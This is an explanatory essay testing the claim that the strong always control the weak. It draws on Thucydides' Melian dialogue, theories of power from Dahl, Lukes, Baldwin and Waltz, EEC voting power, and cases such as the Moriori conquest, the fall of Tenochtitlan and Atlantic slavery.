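# Do the More Powerful Always Control the Weaker? The Claim and Its Limits

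## What does the claim say, and who has made it?

The claim that the more powerful control the weaker is a generalisation about politics, though some proponents extend it to animals and even to gods. Proponents usually present it as a law that when one party is much stronger than another, the stronger decides what happens and the weaker puts up with it. In international relations, the idea belongs to realism, a tradition that explains how states behave in terms of power and interest. Realists are generally sceptical that ethics has much bearing on that behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* gives Thucydides' account of a negotiation on the island of Melos, written some 2,400 years ago, as a clear example of this attitude. Thucydides was the Athenian historian of the war that Athens and Sparta fought from 431 to 404 BC.

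### Melos and Athens, 416 to 404 BC

Melos was a Spartan colony in the Aegean, and unlike the other islands it had refused to join the Athenian empire. In the summer of 416 BC Athens sent 38 ships and more than 3,000 soldiers against it. (Translations differ on the exact number. Richard Crawley's, which Fordham University reproduces, gives 1,600 Athenian heavy infantry, while Rex Warner's version of Thucydides' *Melian Dialogue* gives 1,200.) Before attacking, the generals sent envoys to offer to let Melos keep its land if it became a tribute-paying ally. The Melians proposed neutrality instead. The envoys refused, explaining that Athens' subjects assumed any city still independent was too strong for Athens to take, so leaving the island alone would look like fear.

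The envoys also asked the Melians to keep justice out of the discussion. They said that right is in question only between equals in power, "while the strong do what they can and the weak suffer ...". When the Melians answered that the gods would favour the just side, the envoys said of both gods and men that "by a necessary law of their nature they rule wherever they can". They added that Athens had found this law in force and would leave it in force, and that anyone else with the same power would act the same way.

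The famous line about the strong and the weak is partly Crawley's own wording. The Greek, which Sententiae Antiquae's *The Strong and the Weak* (2019) prints beside several translations, ends with a verb meaning that the weak yield. Mary Beard, writing in The New York Review of Books in 2010, pointed out that Thucydides put no necessity into that clause. Thomas Hobbes, who translated the work in 1629, had the weak "yield to such conditions as they can get", which leaves them some room to bargain. So the line in book 5, chapter 89 describes how strong and weak parties behave. Necessity comes up in chapter 105, which says that the strong necessarily rule where they can, but not that they always can.

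Athenian speakers make the claim more bluntly in an earlier book of Thucydides' *History of the Peloponnesian War*. Defending their empire at Sparta before the war, they argue that it has "always been the law that the weaker should be subject to the stronger". But they also think rulers deserve praise for being more just than their position compels them to be, which would make little sense if the strong always took everything they could.

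The Melians refused the offer. They trusted in the fortune of war, in the gods and above all in Sparta, which sent no help. The Athenians walled the city in. The Melians twice captured part of the siege lines and brought in grain the first time, but in the winter reinforcements arrived from Athens and someone inside the city turned traitor. After the surrender the Athenians killed the grown men they captured, sold the women and children as slaves, and settled 500 colonists of their own on the island.

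Athens was itself defeated within twelve years. In 415 it sent an expedition to Sicily, and by 413 it had lost the entire force. In 405 the Spartan admiral Lysander decisively defeated its fleet at Aegospotami. Xenophon writes in *Hellenica* that nobody in Athens slept the night the news arrived, because people expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians and to other small cities. Lysander gathered as many of the surviving Melians as he could and gave them back their home. According to *Athens and Melos*, one Melian exile had held a command in the Spartan navy at Aegospotami.

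Athens, blockaded and starving, surrendered in 404 BC. Corinth and Thebes wanted the city destroyed. According to Livius' *Xenophon on the surrender of Athens*, the Spartans replied that they would not enslave a Greek city which had done such great things for Greece in its time of supreme danger. Instead, they made the Athenians pull down the Long Walls and the fortifications of the port, give up all but twelve ships, take back their exiles, and have the same friends and enemies as Sparta.

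Athens' defeat is consistent with the claim, since Sparta had by then become the stronger party and did take control. But the Spartans did much less than they could have, out of some mixture of gratitude and calculation. The Athenian envoys at Melos had themselves admitted that they feared a rival empire less than subjects who might rise up and overpower their rulers, which is awkward for their law.

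### Did Thucydides agree with the envoys?

Thucydides gives these words to speakers. He was in exile in 416 and cannot have heard the exchange, and he admits that he did not hear all the speeches in his book and could not perfectly recall others. Scholars have long disagreed about how much he invented. Donald Kagan, a historian of the war, holds that serious invention would destroy Thucydides' credibility, so he takes the speeches as broadly reliable. Beard sides with scholars who care more about the role of the speeches in the design of the work.

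That design supports more than one reading. Realists tend to take the envoys' lines as Thucydides' own view. Their critics reply that the next major event in the narrative is the Sicilian disaster, and that Thucydides was showing the arrogance that ruined Athens. Morley, in *Thucydides Traps* (2026), remarks that most of the general statements readers like to quote come from characters, many of them devious. Bosworth, in *The Humanitarian Aspect of the Melian Dialogue*, is kinder to the Athenians than most, and reads the moral judgement as falling mainly on the Melians for holding out against overwhelming force.

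Whether Thucydides agreed with the envoys matters a good deal for understanding him, but much less for deciding whether the claim is true. If he did agree, the claim has one well-informed supporter. The envoys had a reason to make the claim whether or not they believed it, because a city that thinks resistance is hopeless is more likely to surrender and spare its attacker a long siege.

### The moral version

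Callicles, an Athenian aristocrat in Plato's *Gorgias*, makes the argument from right that the envoys waived. He thinks ordinary morality is an invention of the weak majority, who call it unjust to seek an advantage over others because they cannot get one for themselves. He says nature shows instead that "it is right for the better to have advantage of the worse" (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1925). As evidence he cites the animal world and the Persian invasions of Greece under Xerxes and of Scythia under his father, Darius.

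The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Callicles and Thrasymachus* sets the argument out in steps:

1. Observing nature can disclose what is naturally just.
2. The place to observe nature is where moral conventions have no hold, which means among animals and between states.
3. There the strong dominate and exploit the weak.
4. Therefore it is naturally just for the strong to rule the weak and to have more than they do.

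The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Most modern readers would reject the first, on David Hume's principle that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Plato could hardly object on that ground, since he also appeals to nature. The observation in step 3 is also open to doubt. Both Persian invasions failed, so they are odd examples of the strong ruling the weak. Socrates adds that the many must be the stronger on Callicles' own account, since they hold the gifted few in check.

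Someone who thinks domination is universal but wrong accepts the descriptive claim and rejects the moral one. Callicles could do the reverse and still insist that the strong ought to rule even if they seldom did. In Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus says that the rulers of every city make laws to their own advantage and call obedience just, but scholars still argue over whether he also thinks they should. Wars, revolts and treaties are evidence only about the descriptive claim.

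### Miller and Carney in January 2026

Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff, restated that descriptive claim in terms close to the Athenians' on 5 January 2026, while discussing the American raid on Venezuela with CNN's Jake Tapper. Miller said that people can talk about international niceties, but that strength, force and power govern the real world. Froman's *Getting Might Right* quotes him calling these "iron laws of the world that have existed since the beginning of time". Axios' *Miller says no one would stop U.S. from seizing Greenland* reports that prediction from the same interview.

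Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, conceded that those were the rules for most of human history. But he objected that after two world wars and the Holocaust, governments decided together to move away from them and built a system of rules that held back America's rivals too. If he is right, "iron law" is the wrong description, because governments cannot decide to stop following a law of nature.

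Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, took up the Greek text itself in a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January. Brock University's *Why ancient lessons cited by Carney remain relevant to today's shifting world* (2026) traces the speech back to the Melian dialogue. In *Davos 2026*, Carney (2026) complained that the aphorism about the strong and the weak "is presented as inevitable, as the natural logic of international relations reasserting itself". The envoys at Melos had promised safety in return for compliance, but Carney said that countries that believe the aphorism and go along with the powerful in the hope of safety won't get it.

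Carney borrowed the rest of the argument from Václav Havel, the Czech dissident who later became president. In Havel's essay *The Power of the Powerless*, a greengrocer puts a communist slogan he does not believe in his shop window every morning. Every other shopkeeper does the same, and their obedience helps to keep the system in place. Carney concluded that middle powers should stop pretending and join forces. He granted that great powers have the market size, military capacity and leverage to dictate terms, and that a middle power negotiating alone with one of them does so from weakness. He therefore accepts much of the claim but disputes that domination is inevitable, since weaker states can escape it by pooling their strength. Morley notes a precedent from 1918, when Woodrow Wilson asked whether the strong should "do as they will and the weak suffer without redress".

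### Strength and control

Part of the difficulty with all these statements is that "power" in everyday speech means both what a state has and its success in getting its way. It is safer to use a separate word for each.

*Strength* means the resources an actor holds, such as soldiers, wealth, weapons or skill. It is measured before any contest, because an observer who infers it from the result will always find that the stronger side won. *Control* means the ability to determine what another actor does or what happens to it, whether or not it agrees. A *power asymmetry* is a large difference in strength between two parties. Under these definitions, the claim is about how two measurable things, strength and control, go together.

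Melos shows why the definition of control needs both its parts. Athens decided what happened to the Melians about as completely as anyone can, but it never decided what they did. The Athenian envoys had said they wanted to rule the island without trouble and preserve it for the good of both sides. The Melians refused, so Athens had to carry out a long siege and then repopulate the island. Control also has a scope. After 404 Sparta had a great deal of control over Athens, including whom it would fight and how many ships it could keep, but it was far from controlling everything.

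### Four versions of the claim

With those terms the claim can take at least four forms, and they differ greatly in how much they assert.

Taken as an *exceptionless law*, the claim holds that whenever one party is stronger than another, it controls the other. Phrases such as "always been the law" and "iron laws" express this version. A fair reading leaves out parties that have no dealings with each other. Even so, the claim is refuted by a single case in which a party that was stronger beforehand wanted something from a weaker one and failed to get it. If Persia was stronger than the Greeks and the Scythians, as Callicles assumes, his own examples include two such cases.

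A more cautious proponent will say that the stronger control the weaker *other things being equal*, or so long as nothing interferes. Philosophers call this a ceteris paribus law. Exceptions no longer refute it by themselves, just as a slowly falling feather doesn't refute the theory of gravity, because air resistance explains its slow fall. But the proponent has to say what the interfering factors are and have some evidence for them besides the stronger side's failure. Exceptions with no apparent interfering factor count against this version. So does a list of factors so long that at least one is nearly always present, because the law would then hardly ever apply.

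As a *statistical tendency*, the claim is that the stronger party gets control more often than not in some stated class of cases, such as wars between states. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton makes this kind of claim about intelligence when he says there are very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. If the stronger party prevailed half the time or less in a fair sample of the class, that would count against the tendency. But a fair sample is hard to get. Melos is famous because it refused to submit to Athens, while the other islands gave in and no dialogue with them survives. A historian who counted only sieges would therefore miss most of the control that Athens had. This distortion is called a selection effect, and it arises when the cases we can see are not typical of all cases.

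The envoys' advice to submit required only that the stronger side usually prevails. The Melians argued correctly that the fortune of war is sometimes more even than the two sides' numbers. But they could either pay tribute and keep their land or fight and risk destruction. Unless they valued independence far above everything else, poor odds were reason enough to submit.

The *weak version* is only that strength makes control possible. Having more soldiers or money gives a party means of control that it would otherwise lack, so a strong state that fails to control a weaker one, or never tries, is not a counterexample. The claim would be false only if added strength generally did not increase what a party could impose on others, and nobody in the argument, Carney included, believes that. It also cannot be used to predict the outcome of any particular contest, and it would not have helped the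 Melians decide what to do.

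## Is the claim true by definition?

Whether the claim can be false depends on what "more powerful" means. If it means "better able to control others", the claim is only that those who can control others can control others. No war or revolt could refute that, and nobody would learn anything from it. If it means "has more soldiers, money or weapons", the claim can be false, and the question is how often it is.

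People who make the claim don't always keep to one meaning of "powerful". They start by measuring power in armies and wealth, which makes the claim worth hearing. When somebody brings up a strong state that lost, they are tempted to reply that it can't really have been the more powerful side. That reply redefines the more powerful side as whichever one wins, which makes the claim true by definition and therefore empty.

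Scholars have not agreed on what "power" means either. William Riker, an American political scientist, admitted in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964) that his profession was "still not at all sure of what we are talking about". But the best-known definitions all equate power with getting one's way rather than with resources.

### Power as getting one's way

The German sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. It could rest on a general's army or a preacher's charm. If "power" has this meaning, the more powerful are by definition more likely to get their way.

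In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl tried to make power measurable. He defined A's power over B as the extent to which A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Someone who stands on a street corner and tells drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, even if they all comply, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who sends the same drivers down a side street does have power over them.

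Dahl measures the amount of A's power, *M*, as a difference between two probabilities:

*M* = *p*₁ − *p*₂

Here *p*₁ is the probability that B does a certain thing if A acts, and *p*₂ is the probability if A does not. Dahl imagines a student, Jones, who has a 1 per cent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If a polite request leaves the chance at 1 per cent, *M* is 0. If a threat to fail Jones raises it to 99 per cent, *M* is 0.98. *M* can also be negative, as when a son reliably goes swimming instead if his father asks him to mow the lawn.

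Dahl separates this amount from the *base* of power, the resources that A can exploit. He points out that people who compare the bases of rulers or states assume that a difference in resources is very likely to produce a difference in how others respond. That assumption is the claim in a form that evidence can test, by showing whether *M* increases as the base gets larger.

In practice *p*₂ is hard to determine because it concerns something that didn't happen. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 American senators by their influence on Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. They had no systematic record of what each senator had done before a vote, so they inferred it from how the senator voted. Dahl recognized a flaw in this method, which he called the problem of the chameleon. A senator who stayed out of the debate, guessed which side would win and voted with it would be ranked as highly influential.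 Anyone who infers a state's power from its being on the winning side could make the same mistake.

### Control without a visible contest

Dahl's critics objected that researchers who study only decisions miss the issues that never come up for decision. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, use the term "nondecision-making" for limiting decisions to safe issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. If landlords keep rents off a town council's agenda, researchers will have no vote on rents to count.

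Visible decisions can also make an actor look more powerful than it is. A president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to accept will get most of them passed, but Bachrach and Baratz deny that this proves the president has any power over Congress.

They also deny that having the instruments of power is the same as having power. Their example is an armed sentry who orders approaching men to halt. A man in uniform stops, but only because he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries and would have stopped for an unarmed one. A saboteur runs for the gate, and the sentry shoots him dead. A third man ignores the order because he wants the sentry to kill him. The sentry has the same gun each time, yet Bachrach and Baratz hold that he exercises power over none of the men, and that the third man exercises power over him. Shooting the saboteur was force, which in their terms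 is what someone must resort to when another person won't comply.

In those terms, Athens used force against the Melians but never had power over them. Melos therefore counts against the claim if control requires compliance, but supports it if deciding someone's fate is enough. Anyone who cites Melos should say which meaning of control they are using.

The political theorist Steven Lukes thinks power can work without any conflict, even a suppressed one. The powerful may shape what others want, for instance by influencing their beliefs about their own situation. People may then see a low place in society as natural, or even as good for them.

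If Lukes is right, a count of wars and votes will understate how much control the strong have. But someone determined to save the claim can treat every contented subject as a victim of manipulation, and then no observation of contented subjects would count against it. James Scott, who wrote about slavery, serfdom and peasant societies, disputes that subjects are usually persuaded. He thinks they pretend to consent in public and voice their dissent out of their masters' sight. Real agreement, manufactured agreement and pretence can all look the same to an outsider.

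One way to tell them apart is to find a similar place where the strong party is absent or weaker. Lukes drew on such a comparison by Matthew Crenson, who studied air pollution in Gary and East Chicago, two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago acted against its pollution in 1949. Gary, where a single company, U.S. Steel, dominated the economy, waited until 1962. Crenson found that the company had hardly needed to lobby, because its reputation was enough to discourage people from raising the issue. Two cities are not much evidence, since they may have differed in other ways, but the comparison gives some idea of Dahl's *p*₂, which here is what would have happened in Gary without the company.

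### Strong at what, and against whom?

David Baldwin's *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) discusses why supposedly strong states sometimes fail, as the United States did in Vietnam. Baldwin calls this "the paradox of unrealized power". The usual explanation is that the strong state had the resources to win but lacked the skill or will to use them well. Baldwin prefers to compare the state to a player holding a great bridge hand in a game of poker, because its resources were suited to a different kind of contest.

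He means that a resource is useful only for some purposes and against some people. Nuclear weapons help a state to deter a nuclear attack. They don't help it to win over the population of a faraway country, and a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with them would be sure to lose. Economic resources are different, because money lets people exchange one for another. The owner of an oil field can easily sell it and buy a factory, but a state can't exchange its ability to deter a nuclear attack for the leadership of the Third World.

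Baldwin objects that analysts can use skill and will to excuse any bad estimate of a state's strength, by blaming its failure on clumsy execution or weak commitment. He imagines an analyst who can't understand how a country with so many two-headed goats and so much smog could have lost World War III, and who concludes that its leaders must have lacked skill or commitment. Baldwin accepts that skill and commitment affect results, but he wants analysts to include them in the original estimate. An American planner who thought in 1964 that North Vietnam would outlast the United States could have recorded that prediction, and the outcome would then have been evidence about the planner's theory.

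Taken too far, this remedy makes the claim nearly true by definition again. Baldwin holds that if B's values and skills make it impossible for A to influence B, nobody should have credited A with potential power over B. An analyst who follows that advice all the way will end up estimating strength by forecasting who will succeed. The claim would then mean only that the parties we expect to prevail usually do. A useful measure has to be specific to a kind of task, such as taking a walled city, without being fitted to a single case. The Athenians, for example, had ample means to starve out a small city, but nothing they had brought would make the Melians willing allies.

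Kenneth Waltz, one of the most influential realists, took the opposite view in *Theory of International Politics*, also published in 1979. He thought that defining power as getting others to do what one wants confuses a cause with its effect. He ranked states by their capabilities: population and territory, resources, economic and military strength, political stability and competence. Whether a state with great capabilities gets its way also depends on its strategy and circumstances. On this view, it is no paradox that the United States was very powerful and still did not get what it wanted in Vietnam.

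Waltz's usage is better for testing the claim because it allows the claim to be false. Baldwin could fairly answer that a single ranking hides what each capability is good for. Knowing who won a war can also bias how some items on Waltz's list are judged. Population and territory can be measured without reference to the result, but it is very easy to judge a government competent because it won.

James March, who had worked with Dahl on the senators, doubted that power explains much, however it is defined. *The Domain of Politics* quotes his 1966 verdict that "power is a disappointing concept" that helps surprisingly little in understanding complex social systems. March looked at models in which each party has a fixed amount of strength and those amounts determine the outcome. When the weaker party wins anyway, a theorist can say that the stronger one didn't use its full strength. That may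 well be true, but unless someone can measure how much strength each side used, this explanation will fit any result.

March also considered that outcomes might have nothing to do with power. If coin tosses settled every dispute, about one party in 32 would still win five in a row, and historians would probably find reasons for its success. His doubts are more serious for a legislature, where many people bargain over many issues at once, than for a siege, where the outcome depends mostly on a few countable things, such as food and soldiers.

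### Luxembourg's vote in 1958

Voting bodies are unusual in that an observer can count the members' resources exactly and calculate how much influence their votes give. The standard example is the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. From 1958, Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. The Council usually needed 12 of these 17 votes to adopt a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive.

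A member is *decisive* if a proposal would pass with that member's support and fail without it. For each member, there are 32 possible combinations of supporters among the other five, from none to all.

- Germany is decisive when the other supporters have between 8 and 11 votes. That is so in six combinations that include both France and Italy, and in four that include only one of them along with Belgium and the Netherlands. The total is 10, and France and Italy are in the same position.
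- Belgium is decisive when the other supporters have 10 or 11 votes. They must then be two of the large states and the Netherlands, with or without Luxembourg. There are three ways to choose the two large states, so the total is 6. The same goes for the Netherlands.
- Luxembourg is decisive only when the other supporters have exactly 11 votes. They never do, because every other member has an even number of votes.

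*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) applies the Penrose-Banzhaf index of voting power to the Council. A member's index is the share of the 32 combinations in which that member is decisive. If all the combinations are equally likely, this share equals the chance that a proposal passes if the member votes yes, minus the chance that it passes if the member votes no, which is Dahl's *M*.

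| Member | Votes | Passes if it votes yes | Passes if it votes no | Decisive in | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy (each) | 4 | 12 of 32 | 2 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 0.3125 |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 10 of 32 | 4 of 32 | 6 of 32 | 0.1875 |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 7 of 32 | 7 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 0 |

Luxembourg had about 6 per cent of the votes, but under this rule its vote could never change the result. Belgium had half as many votes as Germany but was decisive 60 per cent as often. If the treaty had set the quota at 11 instead of 12, with every country's votes unchanged, Luxembourg would have been decisive in six combinations, as many as Belgium. This example illustrates Baldwin's point about resources.

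Luxembourg was powerless in the Council only on proposals from the Commission, though textbooks often call it powerless without that qualification. On some other matters, the 12 votes required had to come from at least four of the six states. Germany, France and Italy had 12 votes between them but needed a fourth state, so Luxembourg was decisive in one combination, when it joined those three.

Luxembourg also had close allies in Belgium and the Netherlands, its partners in the Benelux union. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* gives each of the three an index of 0.1875 if they had always voted together for whatever two of them preferred. Luxembourg would have gained a good deal without its partners losing anything.

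Luxembourg also had influence outside voting. When France boycotted the Council in 1965, Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, used his good relations with the other members to keep them talking. He proposed the compromise that ended the crisis by giving every member an informal veto where its vital interests were at stake. The index treats every combination of supporters as equally likely and does not account for friendships or mediation. An index of zero is therefore much better evidence about one voting rule than about Luxembourg's place in Europe.

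### Control over others and control over one's own affairs

Luxembourg worked hard for European integration and largely got what it wanted, without the power to order anyone to do anything. One sense of "control" covers this kind of success. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. They are concerned with what people might lose as AI systems spread, and they think discussions of the subject focus too much on control over the systems and too little on whether people can still get what they need. They give the example of a farmer who cannot cook and so goes hungry even after a great harvest.

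Control in this sense doesn't require anyone to be subordinate. If the Melians had stayed neutral by their own efforts, they would have controlled their own affairs without ruling anyone. Two parties can both have this kind of control, or both lack it, whereas in a direct dispute one side's control over the other leaves the other with less.

The definition is probably closer to what most people want power for. It is harder to test with, though, because the result depends on which goals are "plausibly attainable", and Chin and colleagues leave that to the context and to whoever sets the goal. People who have learned to want only what their ruler allows could reach every goal they set and so count as being in control, which is the situation that worried Lukes. A strong state that failed could also always claim that its goal had never been attainable. The claim about the strong and the weak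 concerns who decides for whom, so the test should use control over others. Whether the weaker side got what it wanted still matters in each case, since it may not have wanted to control anyone.

### Measuring strength beforehand

A fair test of the claim has to measure strength before anyone knows the outcome. It also has to state in advance what the stronger party is trying to get, from whom, and what would count as getting it. The measure can include will and skill, as long as the evidence for them comes from something other than the result, such as a government's conduct in earlier wars or its public support when the fighting began. Historians nearly always know who won, so the best they can do is count the same things on both sides as of a chosen date, using a rule they would also apply if the other side had won.

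Whether a case fits the claim can depend on when power is measured. The surrender of Athens in 404 BC fits if power is measured after the battle of Aegospotami. But to show that Sparta won the battle itself because it was stronger, one needs evidence from before the fighting, when Athens still had about 180 ships there. Persia's payments for Sparta's crews are such evidence, because an observer could have known about them a year earlier.

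## When has superior strength brought near-complete control?

The claim looks most convincing where one group controlled another so tightly that the weaker group had almost no say in where they lived, whom they married or whether they survived. This happened to the Moriori of the Chatham Islands after 1835, to the people of the Aztec capital after 1521, and to millions of Africans whom Europeans enslaved in the Americas. Even in these cases, it can be hard to tell which side was stronger beforehand.

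### The Chatham Islands, 1835 to 1870

The Moriori are a Polynesian people whose ancestors settled the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand's South Island, between about 1000 and 1400. According to their tradition, an ancestor named Nunuku-whenua made them give up killing. Men who quarrelled fought with long staffs and stopped at first blood. The New Zealand Government's *Deed of Settlement of Historical Claims* (2020), which includes an official history, concludes that Moriori largely kept this law and ostracised those who broke it.

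In November and December 1835 a British ship, the *Rodney*, brought about 900 people of two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, from Wellington in two crowded voyages. These tribes had themselves been the weaker side in the Musket Wars, which tribes fought with guns bought from European traders, and other Māori had driven them from their home in Taranaki. *Te Manutukutuku* (2001), the newsletter of the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates historical claims against the Crown, puts the number of Moriori at about 1,600. Te Ara, the government's encyclopedia, says the newcomers arrived severely weakened and Moriori nursed them back to health.

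The invaders had fewer people, but they had muskets, tomahawks and recent experience of war. RNZ's *Moriori*, a programme by New Zealand's public broadcaster, quotes Paki Whara, a Ngāti Tama man, on what his people had heard before they sailed: the islanders were very numerous, but "do not understand how to fight, and have no weapons". A fair test of the claim needs this kind of advance estimate, although this one comes from a recollection published in 1892.

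About a month after landing, armed parties began walking through Moriori territory and telling the inhabitants that they had lost their land and were now vassals. They killed people who resisted. Early in 1836 nearly a thousand Moriori met at Te Awapātiki, a sacred place on the east coast, and argued for three days. The younger men wanted a combined attack. They expected many deaths but thought they would win, since they outnumbered the invaders two to one. Two elders, Torea and Tapata, replied that Nunuku's law allowed no exceptions. The council sided with the elders and decided to offer to share the land.

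The Moriori never got to make their offer. According to RNZ, two Ngāti Tama chiefs came across the meeting and left before it ended, so they may have believed that the Moriori were going to attack. The invaders attacked as the Moriori went home. According to Māori accounts from the 1870s, they killed around 300 people, about a sixth of the population. They enslaved the survivors, split up their communities and forbade them to marry or have children. One of the conquerors, Toenga, told a court in 1870 that his people had killed some of those who ran away, and that this was how he knew the land was theirs. Te Ara's *Chatham Islands* records that Moriori were later proud that they had not killed a single Māori.

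In 1862 the surviving elders wrote down the name of every Moriori they could remember who had been alive in 1835. The *1862 Moriori Petition* (2018) gives the totals:

| Fate | People |
|---|---|
| Killed by the invaders | 226 |
| Died of abuse, despair or other causes in slavery | 1,336 |
| Still alive | 101 |
| All names | 1,663 |

The list leaves out many children whose names nobody could recall. Some of the 1,336 would have died within 27 years anyway, and European diseases killed many. But a people forbidden to have children could not replace its dead. Officials counted fewer than 300 Moriori in 1848 and 160 in 1861. (The second figure may be higher than the elders' 101 because it includes people born after the invasion.)

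More complete control is hard to imagine, but the case is weaker evidence for the claim than the outcome suggests. Muskets might well have beaten greater numbers in a pitched battle, but nobody knows, because the larger side had a law against fighting one.

Belief in the claim also did some harm to the Moriori. Nineteenth-century ethnologists assumed that weaker "races" must give way to stronger ones, and this made collectors keen to acquire Moriori skulls before the people died out. State school journals later taught New Zealand children that the Moriori were inferior and extinct, but the trust that represents them now has about 2,000 registered members.

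### Mexico, 1519 to 1521

Tens of thousands of Mesoamericans fought alongside Hernán Cortés in the conquest of Mexico. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo says the popular version, in which Cortés and 500 Spaniards overthrow the Aztec empire by courage and superior weapons, is a blatant falsehood because it leaves these allies out. Cortés did land with roughly 500 soldiers, and he had about 900 Spaniards when he besieged the capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521. Even if his allies had numbered only 20,000, fewer than one in twenty of the besiegers would have been Spanish.

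The most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a state of about 1,400 square kilometres. The Aztec empire surrounded it completely and sent many campaigns against it without success, according to Fargher, Blanton and Heredia Espinoza. Tlaxcala was therefore an exception to the claim even before the Spanish arrived. Its warriors also fought Cortés in September 1519, before its leaders decided he would be more useful as an ally. They gave him food, soldiers, knowledge of the country and a place to retreat when the Aztecs drove him out of Tenochtitlan in 1520.

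Smallpox reached the capital at the end of that year and killed the ruler, leaving an inexperienced successor to face the siege. The economic historian Philip Hoffman, in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), doubts that the disease decided the war. It killed Cortés's allies as well, and enough Aztec warriors survived to hold out for three months. But it did help Cortés by letting him choose loyal men to replace the allied leaders who died.

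Which side was stronger depends on when one measures and whom one counts. An observer in early 1519 would have ranked the Aztecs well above Tlaxcala and far above the few hundred Spaniards on the coast. By the spring of 1521, the alliance besieging Tenochtitlan had steel, horses, cannon and a very large army, and the city had just been through an epidemic. The fall of Tenochtitlan therefore fits the claim if the alliance counts as one party, but not if one compares Spain's expedition alone with the Aztec empire as they stood two years earlier.

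The Spaniards went on to rule the people who had supplied most of the army. Carballo thinks the allies had expected something else, because a victorious city in central Mexico usually taxed its neighbours and left their politics and religion alone. Macmillan's *The Conquest of Mexico*, a college textbook, describes a similar mismatch in how the two sides fought. The Aztecs expected an enemy to give up and pay tribute once fighting became too damaging, while the Spaniards set out to destroy the enemy's ability to fight. Tlaxcala pressed for semi-autonomy for the rest of the century. Its historians supported the effort by giving the king a history in which Tlaxcala had always been loyal, with pictures of townspeople giving Cortés turkeys where other sources record a battle.

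### Did Europeans win by weapons or by allies?

Hoffman uses Mexico in a larger argument about how Europeans came to rule so much of the world. By his figures, they controlled 35 per cent of its land in 1800 and 84 per cent in 1914, counting Europe itself and former colonies. He explains this by gunpowder technology, in which he includes ships, fortresses, pikes, swords and the discipline to use them well. At Tenochtitlan, an island city in a lake, Cortés built thirteen small armed galleys to deal with the archers in canoes who attacked men on the causeways. Hoffman thinks disease cannot be the main reason for European rule, because Asians had the same immunity as Europeans.

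Hoffman's best example is Francisco Pizarro's victory in Peru in 1532. With 167 men and no native allies, Pizarro surprised an imperial bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000, crushed it and captured the Inca emperor. At Malacca, in what is now Malaysia, Portuguese troops took the port despite being outnumbered nearly twenty to one, and used their pikes to turn back war elephants.

J. C. Sharman, a professor of international relations at Cambridge, disagrees with almost all of this. In *Myths of military revolution*, he argues that European expeditions overseas lacked the features that defined the new warfare in Europe. Before the Industrial Revolution, he says, Europeans expanded by winning local support and above all by deferring to powerful non-Western rulers. In his book *Empires of the Weak* (2019), he denies that they had a military edge over Asia or Africa in that period and argues that any gaps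 usually closed quickly. According to a review in the New York Journal of Books, he attributes European expansion in the Americas to local alliances and disease.

Each of them seems to be half right about Mexico. Tlaxcala had fought the Aztecs for decades without taking their capital, and the Aztecs had driven the Spaniards out of it. Together, Tlaxcala and the Spaniards took the city within about a year. Pizarro's victory is harder for Sharman to explain, although it owed much to surprise and the capture of one man, and the Spaniards had native help when they later held Cuzco against a huge Inca army.

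Hoffman says his notion of technology must include "everything that made victory more likely", down to training and administration. Almost any European victory would then count as a victory for technology, which makes the explanation true by definition. This objection doesn't apply to his specific points about galleys and pikes, since one can ask what would have happened without them.

Sharman's argument does not weaken the idea that the strong rule the weak, though it is sometimes read that way.

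If European traders deferred to Mughal or Qing emperors because those emperors were stronger, the traders behaved as the claim predicts, and the assumption that the Europeans were stronger is wrong.

### Atlantic slavery and Saint-Domingue

Between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, slave ships took about 12.5 million Africans on board, and nearly two million of them died before reaching land. Slaveholders in the Americas kept large populations enslaved for generations, often while heavily outnumbered. Eighteenth-century Jamaica had about ten enslaved people for every white colonist.

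Slaveholders relied on law for much of their daily control. Under the Barbados slave code of 1661, which Jamaica and South Carolina copied, enslaved people needed a written pass to leave the plantation, and a master who killed someone while punishing him faced no penalty. Louis XIV's *Code Noir* of 1685 barred enslaved people in French colonies from carrying weapons, and barred those with different masters from gathering by day or night. Under the same code, a runaway who stayed away for a month could have his ears cut off, and the penalty for a third attempt was death. A Virginia law of 1662 gave children their mother's status, so slavery could continue there without further captures.

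Militias, patrols, garrisons and warships backed these laws. Isolation also made captives easier to control. Those on one plantation often came from different parts of Africa and had no common language at first, and owners could sell anyone away from family and friends. Authorities also rewarded informers. In 1800 two enslaved men in Virginia revealed that a blacksmith named Gabriel planned to march on Richmond, and the state hanged him and about 25 others.

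Enslaved people resisted anyway. Historians estimate that captives revolted on perhaps one slaving voyage in ten. More than a thousand people rose up in Jamaica in Tacky's Revolt in 1760, and soldiers, sailors and militia took many months to put down the last of them. Tens of thousands joined another Jamaican rising at the end of 1831. Troops crushed it within weeks, but the brutal reprisals strengthened the British campaign against slavery, and Parliament voted to abolish it in 1833. A revolt could therefore help to end slavery even if it failed militarily, though only one revolt produced an independent state.

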